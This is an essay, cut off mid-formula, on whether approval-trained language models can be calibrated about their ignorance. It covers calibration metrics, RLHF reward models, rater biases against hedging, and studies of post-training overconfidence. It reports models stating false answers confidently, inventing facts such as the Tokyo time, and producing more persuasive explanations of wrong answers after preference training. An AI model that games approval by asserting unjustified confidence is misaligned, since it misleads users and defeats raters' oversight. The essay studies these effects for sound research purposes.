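# Can a Model Trained on Human Approval Be Calibrated About Its Own Ignorance?

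## What does it mean for a model to know what it does not know?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Developers first train it to predict existing text, much of it from the web, and then train it further to answer questions. Much of this second stage relies on human approval. Hired raters compare the model's answers and pick the ones they prefer, and training makes answers like those more likely. Raters often cannot quickly check the answers they are grading.

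Suppose a user asks for the capital of Mauritania and the model drafts two replies. One reads "The capital of Mauritania is Nouadhibou, a port city on the Atlantic coast." The other reads "I'm not sure." The first reply is wrong, because Nouadhibou is a real port but the capital is Nouakchott. The user would do better with the second reply and a search engine, although the first reply would be better if it were correct. The rater has a long queue of such pairs, has never heard of Nouadhibou, and has to pick a reply with nothing on the screen to show whether the first one is correct.

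Calibration is the measurable version of a model knowing what it does not know. A model with this knowledge would answer firmly when asked to name a city if it was nearly always right about such questions, and would say so when it was guessing.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a large batch of answers, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, and it does not identify which individual answers are wrong.

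The usual measure of departure from it is expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 35 right, which is 70%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. It gives the other 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right, which is 60%, so the gap is zero. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

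The ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bins. If the model had got 40 of the second 50 right, it would have been overconfident by 0.20 in one bin and underconfident by 0.20 in the other, for an ECE of 0.20. If the analyst then merged the two bins, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and the ECE would be zero.

A bigger problem is that ECE can be perfect even when the confidence scores don't show users which answers to look up. The model in the original example got 65 of its 100 answers right. If it had given every answer 65% confidence, its ECE would have been zero. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) therefore separates calibration from discrimination, which is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance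 that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Confidence that carries no information scores 0.5.

When a model may decline to answer, a user needs discrimination. Grimbly tested open models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions professionally translated from English into 16 African languages. Across seven models, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in English (AUROC 0.82) and poorly in the African languages (0.60). Starting with the questions it was most confident about, a model could answer 7.6% of the African-language questions before its error rate rose above its error rate in English. Lower accuracy in those languages explains part of this, but a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed many more. Recalibrating the confidence figures lowered ECE but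 didn't change the 7.6%, because it kept the answers in the same order.

### Where to read a model's confidence

So far "confidence" has been a single number. In practice there are at least four places to look for it.

A model computes token probabilities for every answer it writes. These probabilities apply to specific strings of words, so a model with no doubt about the capital of Mauritania can still split its probability between "Nouakchott" and "The capital is Nouakchott". Verbalised confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "I am 80% sure". Training can shape these statements like any other text the model produces.

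A model can also express uncertainty with hedges, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", and leaving them out signals confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, along with the opening words of a model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. When the reply began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. They relied on replies with emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, and on those with plain openings ("The answer is...") about as often. Users will therefore read an unhedged sentence about Nouadhibou as highly confident, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to high confidence.

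Abstention, or declining to answer, is the coarsest signal because it shows only that confidence fell below some threshold. The threshold depends on the penalty for errors. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). That is 50% when c is 1 and 75% when c is 3. When c is 0, abstaining never has a higher expected score than answering.

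A model can be well calibrated in one of these and badly calibrated in another. Grimbly found verbalised confidence worse calibrated than token probability on the African-language questions, but not on the English ones. Earlier comparisons had disagreed about which of the two signals is better calibrated, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found one reason. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for 20 settings in total. They held each answer and its verbalised confidence fixed and changed only the text placed before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt under which the model had actually produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 settings, this change reversed which signal had the lower calibration error. Claims that a model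 "internally knows" its own uncertainty therefore need to specify which signal was measured and after what prompt.

Raters read only the model's text, so their approval applies directly to verbalised confidence, hedges and abstention. It applies to token probabilities only through the text those probabilities produce.

### Proper scoring rules

If a developer wants a model to report its real confidence, the reward has to make that the best policy. A scoring rule turns a reported probability and an outcome into a number, and it is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) use in *Beyond Binary Rewards* to train models. Let q be the reported confidence, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is (q − a)², and lower is better. If the true chance of being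 right is p, then:

Expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The second term is the loss due to real uncertainty.

Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the distance between q and a, without the square. The expected penalty would be p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q, so whenever p is above 50%, reporting 100% minimizes it. For a model that is 70% likely to be right, the expected penalty is 0.42 if it reports 70% and 0.30 if it reports 100%. Under that rule, a model learns to report more certainty than it has, even if the rule was meant to reward accuracy.

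The Brier score also closes the loophole in ECE. The three imaginary models below each answer 65 out of 100 questions correctly. Lower is better for ECE and Brier, and higher is better for AUROC.

| Reports | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 50 answers (35 right), 60% on 50 (30 right) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.245 |
| 65% on all 100 answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.228 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 40% on 50 (20 right) | 0 | 0.77 | 0.165 |

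Expected calibration error (ECE) cannot distinguish the informative model from the uninformative one. The Brier score ranks the informative model well ahead and the uninformative model slightly above the overconfident one, which seems fair.

All of this requires someone to supply the outcome a. If that person is a rater who can be fooled, the same rule rewards an accurate forecast of the rater's verdict.

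### Training on approval, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main way to train a model on human approval. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the classic recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, and later recipes extend it.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and the model learned to imitate them. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, six for four answers and 36 for nine.

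Those pairs train a second model, the reward model, to predict approval. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives line by line. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

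P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all pairs,

Loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With a one-point gap in the right direction the loss is 0.31. With the same gap in the wrong direction it is 1.31.

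This loss is a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic one, applied to the event "the rater picks this answer". So a reward model can be perfectly calibrated about approval rather than truth. In the Mauritania example, if 60 raters in 100 would choose the Nouadhibou reply over "I'm not sure", the loss is lowest when the false reply scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the honest one. A reward model that has learned the raters' habits correctly will therefore score the false reply higher by that amount every time the pair comes up.

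In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards higher scores. Left alone, this drifts into odd text that happens to score well, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

Maximise the average of r(answer) − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

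The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less it changes to increase reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, solves the same problem by training the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

These formulas have no term for correctness, which affects training only as one of the things raters like. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a pair is often not correct, only better than the alternative. In the InstructGPT project, labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and OpenAI generally told them to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. That was sensible, but it gave the reward model fewer judgments to learn from on specialist questions, so it had to extrapolate more.

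OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labellers to reward epistemic humility, and the model turned out to hedge on easy questions. For example, it replied that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly to blame. The more common worry is that RLHF makes models overconfident. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF tends to raise the confidence that models state.

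### Checking the answer itself

For some tasks, a developer can replace the reward model with a direct test of the answer, a method called training with verifiable rewards. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and a short program extracts its final answer, compares it with 77 and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the program runs the model's solution against unit tests, which are small checks with known results. No such program exists for deciding which of two poems about a goldfish is better, but preference is a reasonable thing to train on for poems. It is a problem for questions that have a right answer the rater does not know, because RLHF still trains on the rater's preference.

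A verifiable reward removes the rater's ignorance from the process, but in its usual form it still gives the model no reason to be calibrated. Damani and colleagues point out that when a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention. In this c = 0 case from above, a guess with a 5% chance of success earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

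Developers now combine both kinds of reward. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose training method other laboratories have followed, finished its training with reinforcement learning that combined verifiable problems with preference-based reward models. The same model may therefore learn arithmetic from a checker and medical advice from someone's impression of what makes a good reply.

### Who can check the answer

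What approval can teach a model about its own ignorance depends on the question, and in particular on who could find out the answer.

Raters can check the answers to some questions on the spot. They can look up the capital of Mauritania in thirty seconds, and they can check the sum of the primes. If they get these wrong, the remedy is to give them more time or better pay.

Some answers can be checked only later or with more work. A forecast of next year's inflation can't be checked until next year. A summary of a long novel takes a rater days to verify, and Ouyang and colleagues mention book summaries as a task that people find hard to evaluate directly. A patch to a program may look fine until a rare input breaks it months later. A proper scoring rule works for all of these once the outcome is known, but most training does not wait for it and uses the rater's impression instead.

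Some questions have answers that no available supervisor can check. Examples include the meaning of a tablet in Linear A, the undeciphered script of Minoan Crete; whether a particular recession would have happened if the central bank had raised rates a quarter earlier; and whether there is a flaw in an argument so long that only the model has followed it to the end. Supervisors can check more answers as tools and experts improve, and a question that is out of reach this year may be routine in five. But more capable models also produce answers that fewer people can follow, which makes checking harder.

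Calibration still has a meaning for questions nobody can check, because it is still either true or false that about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are correct. But ECE, AUROC and the Brier score all require correctness labels, which nobody can provide for these questions. Any argument that a model is calibrated on them must therefore rely on its behaviour on questions that do have labels, or on a training method that doesn't need labels.

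## Do people reward admissions of uncertainty?

"Human overconfidence" can mean two things when people grade a model's answers. A rater may be too sure of their own verdict and approve the Nouadhibou reply without doubting it. Or a rater may mark answers down for hedging, and prefer "It's Nouakchott" to "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". People can easily have one fault without the other. A geography teacher who never gets a capital wrong may still dislike hedging, and someone who likes modest answers may still confidently approve a false one.

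Preference data normally record which reply a rater chose but not how sure the rater was, so overconfidence does harm by leading raters to guess when they should look something up or skip the pair. Random guesses weaken the training signal but don't reverse it. If raters pick a right answer over a wrong one 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the right answer scores log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, higher. At 75%, the gap shrinks to 1.1 points, but the right answer still scores higher. The harm is more serious on questions where most raters make the same mistake, because the wrong answer then gets the higher score.

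Marking down hedges has the narrower effect of changing how the model words its answers, and it would do this even if every rater knew every answer.

### Hedges in the preference data

The best-known evidence on hedges comes from Zhou and colleagues, who put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. When given only the question, the models expressed a level of confidence in only about 5% of answers. When encouraged to reason aloud or state their certainty, they gave emphatic answers 20% of the time and hedged ones 14% of the time. The emphatic answers were wrong 47% of the time and the hedged ones 68%, compared with 75% for guessing. Later models do better. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) used a similar measure and found errors in 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers across languages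 and 11% of those in English, though the figure for a small Llama model was still 49%.

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that base models hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, while models trained with RLHF did the reverse. To find out why, they examined four preference datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The datasets covered web-based answers, summaries, general assistant replies and synthetic instructions, so some of the preferences may not come from people. They counted hedges and emphatic phrases in the preferred and rejected texts. The last column below follows from their counts, since each pair has one preferred text and one rejected text.

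| Phrase in the text | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | How often a text with the phrase won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| Emphatic phrase | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

In direct comparisons, raters slightly preferred plain texts to emphatic ones, and slightly preferred both to hedged texts.

The reward model's scores were far more lopsided than anything in the human data. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings predicts that raters would choose the plain one more than 99 times in 100. The gap may be so large partly because an opening with no answer after it looks nothing like the texts in the datasets,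 so the reward model was extrapolating. Either way, a reward model's low scores for hedges are poor evidence of how much people dislike them.

The human bias against hedging is small. A 47-to-53 split is worth about 0.12 points of reward, roughly a ninth of what a right answer gains from raters who are right 75% of the time. Different instructions could probably outweigh it, as they may have done in the case of InstructGPT's needless hedging. But the bias can still matter where nothing opposes it. Once a model has settled on an answer, hedging doesn't affect whether that answer is right, so even a small penalty can determine whether the model hedges, and further optimisation can enlarge the effect.

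The counts also don't show how much of the 0.12 comes from raters disliking hedging itself. Hedged answers are wrong more often, so a rater who cared only about correctness would also reject them more often. A cleaner test would keep the answer fixed and change only the hedge.

### When people find out who was right

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people use a model's hedges when they get feedback. Players worked through 50 capital-city questions with an imaginary AI named Marvin. For each question, they read Marvin's answer, chose to rely on it or look the answer up, and then got feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up earned nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who relied on all of them would score zero.

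In one version, Marvin was emphatic whenever it was right and hedged whenever it was wrong. Players learned this quickly. In the early rounds, they relied on 94% of the emphatic answers and 7% of the hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, the figures were 99% and nearly 1%.

In another version, Marvin gave five emphatic wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. In those rounds, players relied on 81% of the emphatic answers, although only 66% were right. This was more reasonable than it sounds, because at 66% accuracy, relying on all of them still gains about a third of a point per answer. The overconfidence did more harm in the last 30 rounds, when Marvin was perfectly calibrated but players made the right choice only 86% of the time. In a third version, Marvin began by hedging unnecessarily on five right answers, and those players recovered to 98%. Players who saw the overconfident Marvin even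 began to rely slightly more on hedged answers, though every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

These were groups of 25 people, with the lowest-scoring fifth removed, and real hedges are less tidy than the ones tested. The lasting damage may also not occur in other kinds of work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected tables that an AI had filled in, and the AI's accuracy on the first three screens did not affect how they treated the next seven.

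### Confidence and credibility

Psychologists studied these reactions between people well before anyone graded chatbots. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish several kinds of overconfidence, including overestimating your own performance and overrating yourself relative to others. The kind that matters most for a rater is what they call overprecision, or being too certain that your beliefs are accurate. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answers to questions such as the length of the Nile, the ranges typically miss the true value more than half the time.

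Listeners tend to treat such certainty as a sign of knowledge. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed people forecasts from two imaginary financial advisers, one of whom gave more extreme probabilities. People tended to prefer that adviser and think them more knowledgeable, even though the extra confidence was unjustified. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic. It is somewhat reasonable, since people who know more are often more confident.

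In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had advisers sell their estimates to buyers, who favoured the more confident advisers. Advisers who had to compete for buyers expressed more confidence than those with no rivals. RLHF puts answers in a similar position, because raters compare them with other answers.

Confidence can also backfire. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge witnesses whose testimony turned out to contain an error. The error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and afterwards a hesitant witness could seem more credible than a confident one. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied whether people could learn how accurate advisers had been. People who saw this information gave low ratings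 to advisers who were confident and wrong, but when it was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying the track record of an adviser who sounded sure, which suggests that a confident answer may discourage a rater from checking it.

People can reward calibration when they learn whether an answer was right, but raters don't learn this about answers they can't check. A rater who knows the capital of Mauritania will think better of a wrong answer if it is hedged and worse of a right one, which is roughly how a proper scoring rule works. If the rater doesn't know the capital, a hedge is only evidence that the answer may be wrong, so it always counts against the answer. Even a rater with no bias against modesty can understand the hedge, conclude that the other reply is more likely to be right, and pick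 it.

Even a rater who checks a confident answer and finds it correct can't tell from that one case whether the model knew or guessed. The players in Zhou and colleagues' game saw dozens of answers from the same source and got feedback on each, whereas a rater who judges one pair and moves on gets neither the repeated answers nor the feedback.

### How well raters know their own limits

Raters could limit the damage from their mistakes if they recognised and reported the pairs they were unsure about, but some rating procedures discourage this. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind project, had 475 people check the accuracy of sentences that Gemini had written, with online research allowed. Their ratings matched high-quality reference labels 75.1% of the time, against 87.7% for an AI fact-checker. The form offered "Can't confidently assess",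 but raters were instructed to try to avoid it, and the analysis scored it as wrong, so guessing could only help, as in the c = 0 case. This works for measuring accuracy, but in training data it would record unsure raters' guesses as firm judgments. Raters from the same pool did improve with practice, reaching 82.7% in a later round.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on eight sets of questions, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Panels of three raters were right 62.5% of the time, and agreement within a panel was a weak guide to whether it was right (AUROC 0.64). The confidence that Claude Sonnet and Gemini stated in their own answers was a somewhat better guide (0.73 and 0.68).

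In one of their cases, a trading agent bought shares after an insider tip and then told its manager about the tip. The reference label for its message was "not deceptive", and three unassisted raters agreed. Three other raters saw an AI's suggested answers first, and all three called the message deceptive. Their confidence was 50%, 25% and 50%, lower than that of the unassisted raters. An ordinary preference dataset would record their votes but not their low confidence.

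Across the whole collection, people with AI help were more likely to share the model's mistakes. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, panels without help were right 36.7% of the time, and panels that saw a list of its suggestions were right 20.6% of the time. When Gemini instead split the question into parts and filled in most of them, raters also reported higher confidence. Shi and colleagues did not establish that they had assigned people to these groups at random, so other differences between the groups may explain some of these results.

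Raters' confidence is somewhat informative. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three annotators compared pairs of outputs and marked each choice as a guess, a leaning or certain. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. Even when all three were certain, they still disagreed fairly often, though some of that could reflect differences in taste rather than overconfidence. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that evaluators' confidence in their judgements barely changed with whether a comment contained a logical fallacy. On its own, this doesn't show whether their confidence was justified, because someone who spots fallacies as reliably as they recognise sound arguments should be equally confident about both.

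### What readers infer from a model's answer

Measuring calibration itself requires raters to attach a probability to their verdict. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to read a question and a model's answer with its explanation, then estimate the chance that the answer was right. The researchers measured the model's own confidence from its token probabilities, which participants never saw. The questions were multiple-choice exam questions for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia for GPT-4o.

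People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' token probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. On the exam questions, people also thought the models were right much more often than they were. Some of this overestimate may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They covered the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%, and participants may have expected a more typical set. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUROC, because a mix of easy and hard questions should make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

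In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models explain the same answers in different words, with openings such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure". Participants' estimates fell with each step down in stated certainty. This comes close to the cleaner test that the preference counts lacked, although it measured what people believed, not which answer they would have chosen. Longer explanations also made people more confident in an answer but no better at judging it. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of certainty.

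The researchers then simulated an honest model by keeping only the cases where the wording matched the model's token confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Readers can therefore use honest hedges even without the long run of feedback that Marvin's players had. But it is hard to get a model to hedge honestly, because every honest hedge immediately makes the reader think less of the answer.

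The evidence for better explanations, an obvious alternative, is discouraging. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates judge whether a model's answers to competition maths problems were right. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw the answer alone and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The group is too small to show that explanations do harm, but the explanations didn't help much.

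In larger tests with AI raters, Zhu and colleagues took wrong answers to grade-school maths problems that a rater had accepted on sight, and measured how often the rater rejected them after reading the accompanying explanation. For one 8-billion-parameter model, this happened 72% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 60% of the time after further training on preferences, so the explanations of wrong answers had become more convincing. Adding hedges that matched the model's confidence did not help the AI raters catch errors, which seems to conflict with what Steyvers and colleagues found in people. One possible reason is that the AI raters had to answer yes or no, while the people gave a probability. A hedge can lower an estimate from 90% to 60% without changing a yes to a no.

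### The polite liar

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit to RLHF. For Frankfurt, a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what is true as long as the words have the right effect. DeVilling extends this to any process in which the likely impression on an audience, and not the evidence, determines how firmly a claim is stated, even if nobody intends to deceive. DeVilling argues that RLHF is such a process because raters like fluent, complete answers and penalise "I don't know", which trains the model to assert things whether or not it has grounds for them. In one of DeVilling's transcripts, from October 2024, a model states the exact time in Tokyo, then apologises and agrees when the user points out that it has no access to a clock.

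DeVilling is right that a model's internal confidence can be well calibrated without helping the reader. If that confidence is an accurate 70% but every reply reads "The answer is X", users who trust the model will be wrong 30% of the time with no warning.

The evidence about raters is more limited. DeVilling offers transcripts and citations but no new data on what raters reward, and the preference counts above show only a slight penalty for hedging. In one comparison DeVilling cites, evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical answers to physicians' answers, although nobody had independently checked the accuracy of either. This shows that people can approve of answers without knowing whether they are right, but not that the evaluators penalized doubt.

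DeVilling also writes that truth carries "no gradient" under RLHF, meaning that a model gains nothing from being right. Whether this holds depends on the raters. Let f, the false-approval rate, be the share of wrong answers that a rater approves, and let m, the false-rejection rate, be the share of right answers that the rater rejects. A right answer then wins approval with probability 1 − m and a wrong one with probability f. Being right gains nothing only if these are equal. Zhu and colleagues' undergraduates judged a set of answers of which half were right and half wrong, and they were correct 83.6% of the time without explanations:

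½(1 − m) + ½(1 − f) = 0.836, so (1 − m) − f = 0.67

They accepted right answers about 67 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Using their verdicts as a training reward would strongly favor correct answers on those problems.

On unfamiliar exam questions, where Steyvers and colleagues' participants did little better than chance, the gradient would be much weaker. On questions that no rater can judge, it could vanish, and raters would choose answers for their length, fluency and lack of hedges. DeVilling's description fits these questions best. The proposed remedy is to train raters to penalise unjustified assertions, but on these questions they can't tell which assertions are unjustified.

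## Does training on approval make models overconfident?

Raters mark hedges down slightly and often cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Testing whether this makes models overconfident requires measuring a model before and after training. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known comparison. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave the tokens A, B, C and D. GPT-4 was highly calibrated right after pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, but its calibration was much worse after post-training, which covers all later training and included RLHF. Both versions chose the right option about equally often on a separate collection of exams, so the model had probably not lost knowledge.

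### Sharpened probabilities

Anthropic had seen the same thing a year earlier. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large models without RLHF were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the options were labelled with letters. A version trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked badly miscalibrated, but adjusting the sampling temperature corrected most of the problem.

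Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely options. At temperature T, each probability is raised to the power 1/T and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose a model gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each. At a temperature of 2.5, the first option drops to about 67% and the others rise to about 11% each. The order of the options never changes. Kadavath and colleagues found that this single temperature setting largely fixed calibration on three tests. RLHF had apparently exaggerated the model's confidence by a fairly constant factor and left the underlying information in place. They also warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause damage that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

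Users can't see token probabilities, so a model's stated confidence matters more to them. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked several RLHF models for an answer and the probability that it was right. Because many companies did not reveal token probabilities, they compared this stated confidence with sampled confidence, the share of ten replies that gave the most common answer. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated. On trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for sampled confidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the errors were 0.350 and 0.445. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses, each with a probability, reduced the 0.350 error to 0.198. Claude 1 was an exception, with slightly worse calibration for stated confidence on two of the three question sets.

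This is encouraging for anyone who has to use an RLHF model, but it doesn't show that RLHF didn't harm stated confidence, because Tian and colleagues did not measure it in the same models before RLHF.

### Why predicting text produces calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that a model's confidence in an answer wouldn't be split among different wordings of it. If 35 of the 50 replies name Nouakchott, however they phrase it, the model's confidence in Nouakchott is 70%.

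More than 650 tests covered two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Base models, which have had only pre-training, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, though nobody had trained them to be. Models with under a billion parameters did about as well as those with 70 billion.

The explanation starts from the pre-training loss, which is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to the next token and is therefore proper. If a model puts 70% on its top answer across many questions but is right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by moving some probability away from the top answer whenever the figure is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They argue, with partial proofs and experiments, that pre-training finds such improvements when they are easy to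 learn. For this to work, the model must be able to predict, before writing the first word, which answer it is likely to reach.

That condition is plausible for capital cities but much less so for a problem that takes a page of working. As expected, base models that reasoned step by step were badly calibrated on maths, and they were *under*confident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when it appeared in only a modest share of the samples.

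RLHF, DPO and training on verifiable rewards don't use this loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after any of them. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three 7-billion-parameter models from one family: a base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning and a version with DPO added. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Supervised fine-tuning also turns a base model into an assistant, so that change doesn't seem to cause most of the miscalibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 and found that rewording a question changed the RLHF version's answers more than the base version's.

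This can happen even when raters make no mistakes. Suppose a model's evidence favours Nouakchott over Nouadhibou by 70 to 30, and a perfect grader rewards only right answers. The model gets the most reward on average by naming Nouakchott every time. All 50 sampled replies then agree, which implies 100% confidence if confidence is measured by agreement, although the model is right on only 70% of such questions. We would therefore expect the GPT-4 plot from training that rewards the best answer, whoever does the grading. A model trained this way could still *state* 70%, but whether it does depends on how the reward treats such statements.

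### What reward models pay for

Leng and colleagues compared the confidence models stated before and after training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF) or DPO. They gave the models multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each answer. The models gave a range of scores before this training but mostly high scores after it.

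To find the cause, Leng and colleagues turned to the reward models, using a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better ("chosen") and the other as worse ("rejected"). They attached random confidence scores, with 7 to 10 counting as high and 0 to 3 as low, and compared four arrangements:

- the original pair, with no scores;
- the chosen answer with a low score against the rejected answer with a high one;
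- the chosen answer against itself, once with a high score and once with a low one;
- the rejected answer against itself, in the same way.

When the answers had no confidence scores, the reward models usually rated the chosen answer higher. When the rejected answer had the higher confidence score, they rated it above the chosen one much more often. When the two answers were identical, they consistently gave more reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even if the answer was bad.

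It is less clear how much of this bias reaches a model in ordinary training. Leng and colleagues say that plain PPO worsens calibration, but their results are mixed. For Llama-3-8B answering directly, PPO lowered ECE on four of six question sets. On the everyday-knowledge questions, ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173. If the model was overconfident in every bin, ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. In that case, average confidence rose slightly, from 92.6% to 93.7%, while accuracy rose more, from 71.8% to 76.4%.

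Ordinary training prompts rarely ask for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores has few chances to affect training. Leng and colleagues also ran PPO with the ordinary reward model but added a request for a score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. By the same arithmetic, average confidence was then 99.7%, while accuracy was 77.5%. AUROC fell to 0.51, so the scores carried almost no information about which answers were correct. This is the study's clearest evidence that a learned model of approval can ruin stated confidence. It also suggests that the damage depends heavily on how often the reward model scores such statements during training.

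### Two repairs

Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to remove the bias. PPO-M changes the reward model. It adds high and low confidence scores to both answers in each pair and trains on this loss:

Loss = −log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

The loss falls when the reward model gives higher scores to high confidence on chosen answers and to low confidence on rejected ones. The developer then runs PPO as usual with the corrected reward model.

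PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training:

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − average)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the reward for the answer with its confidence score removed, "average" is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Leng and colleagues set w to 2, which lets the formula be rearranged:

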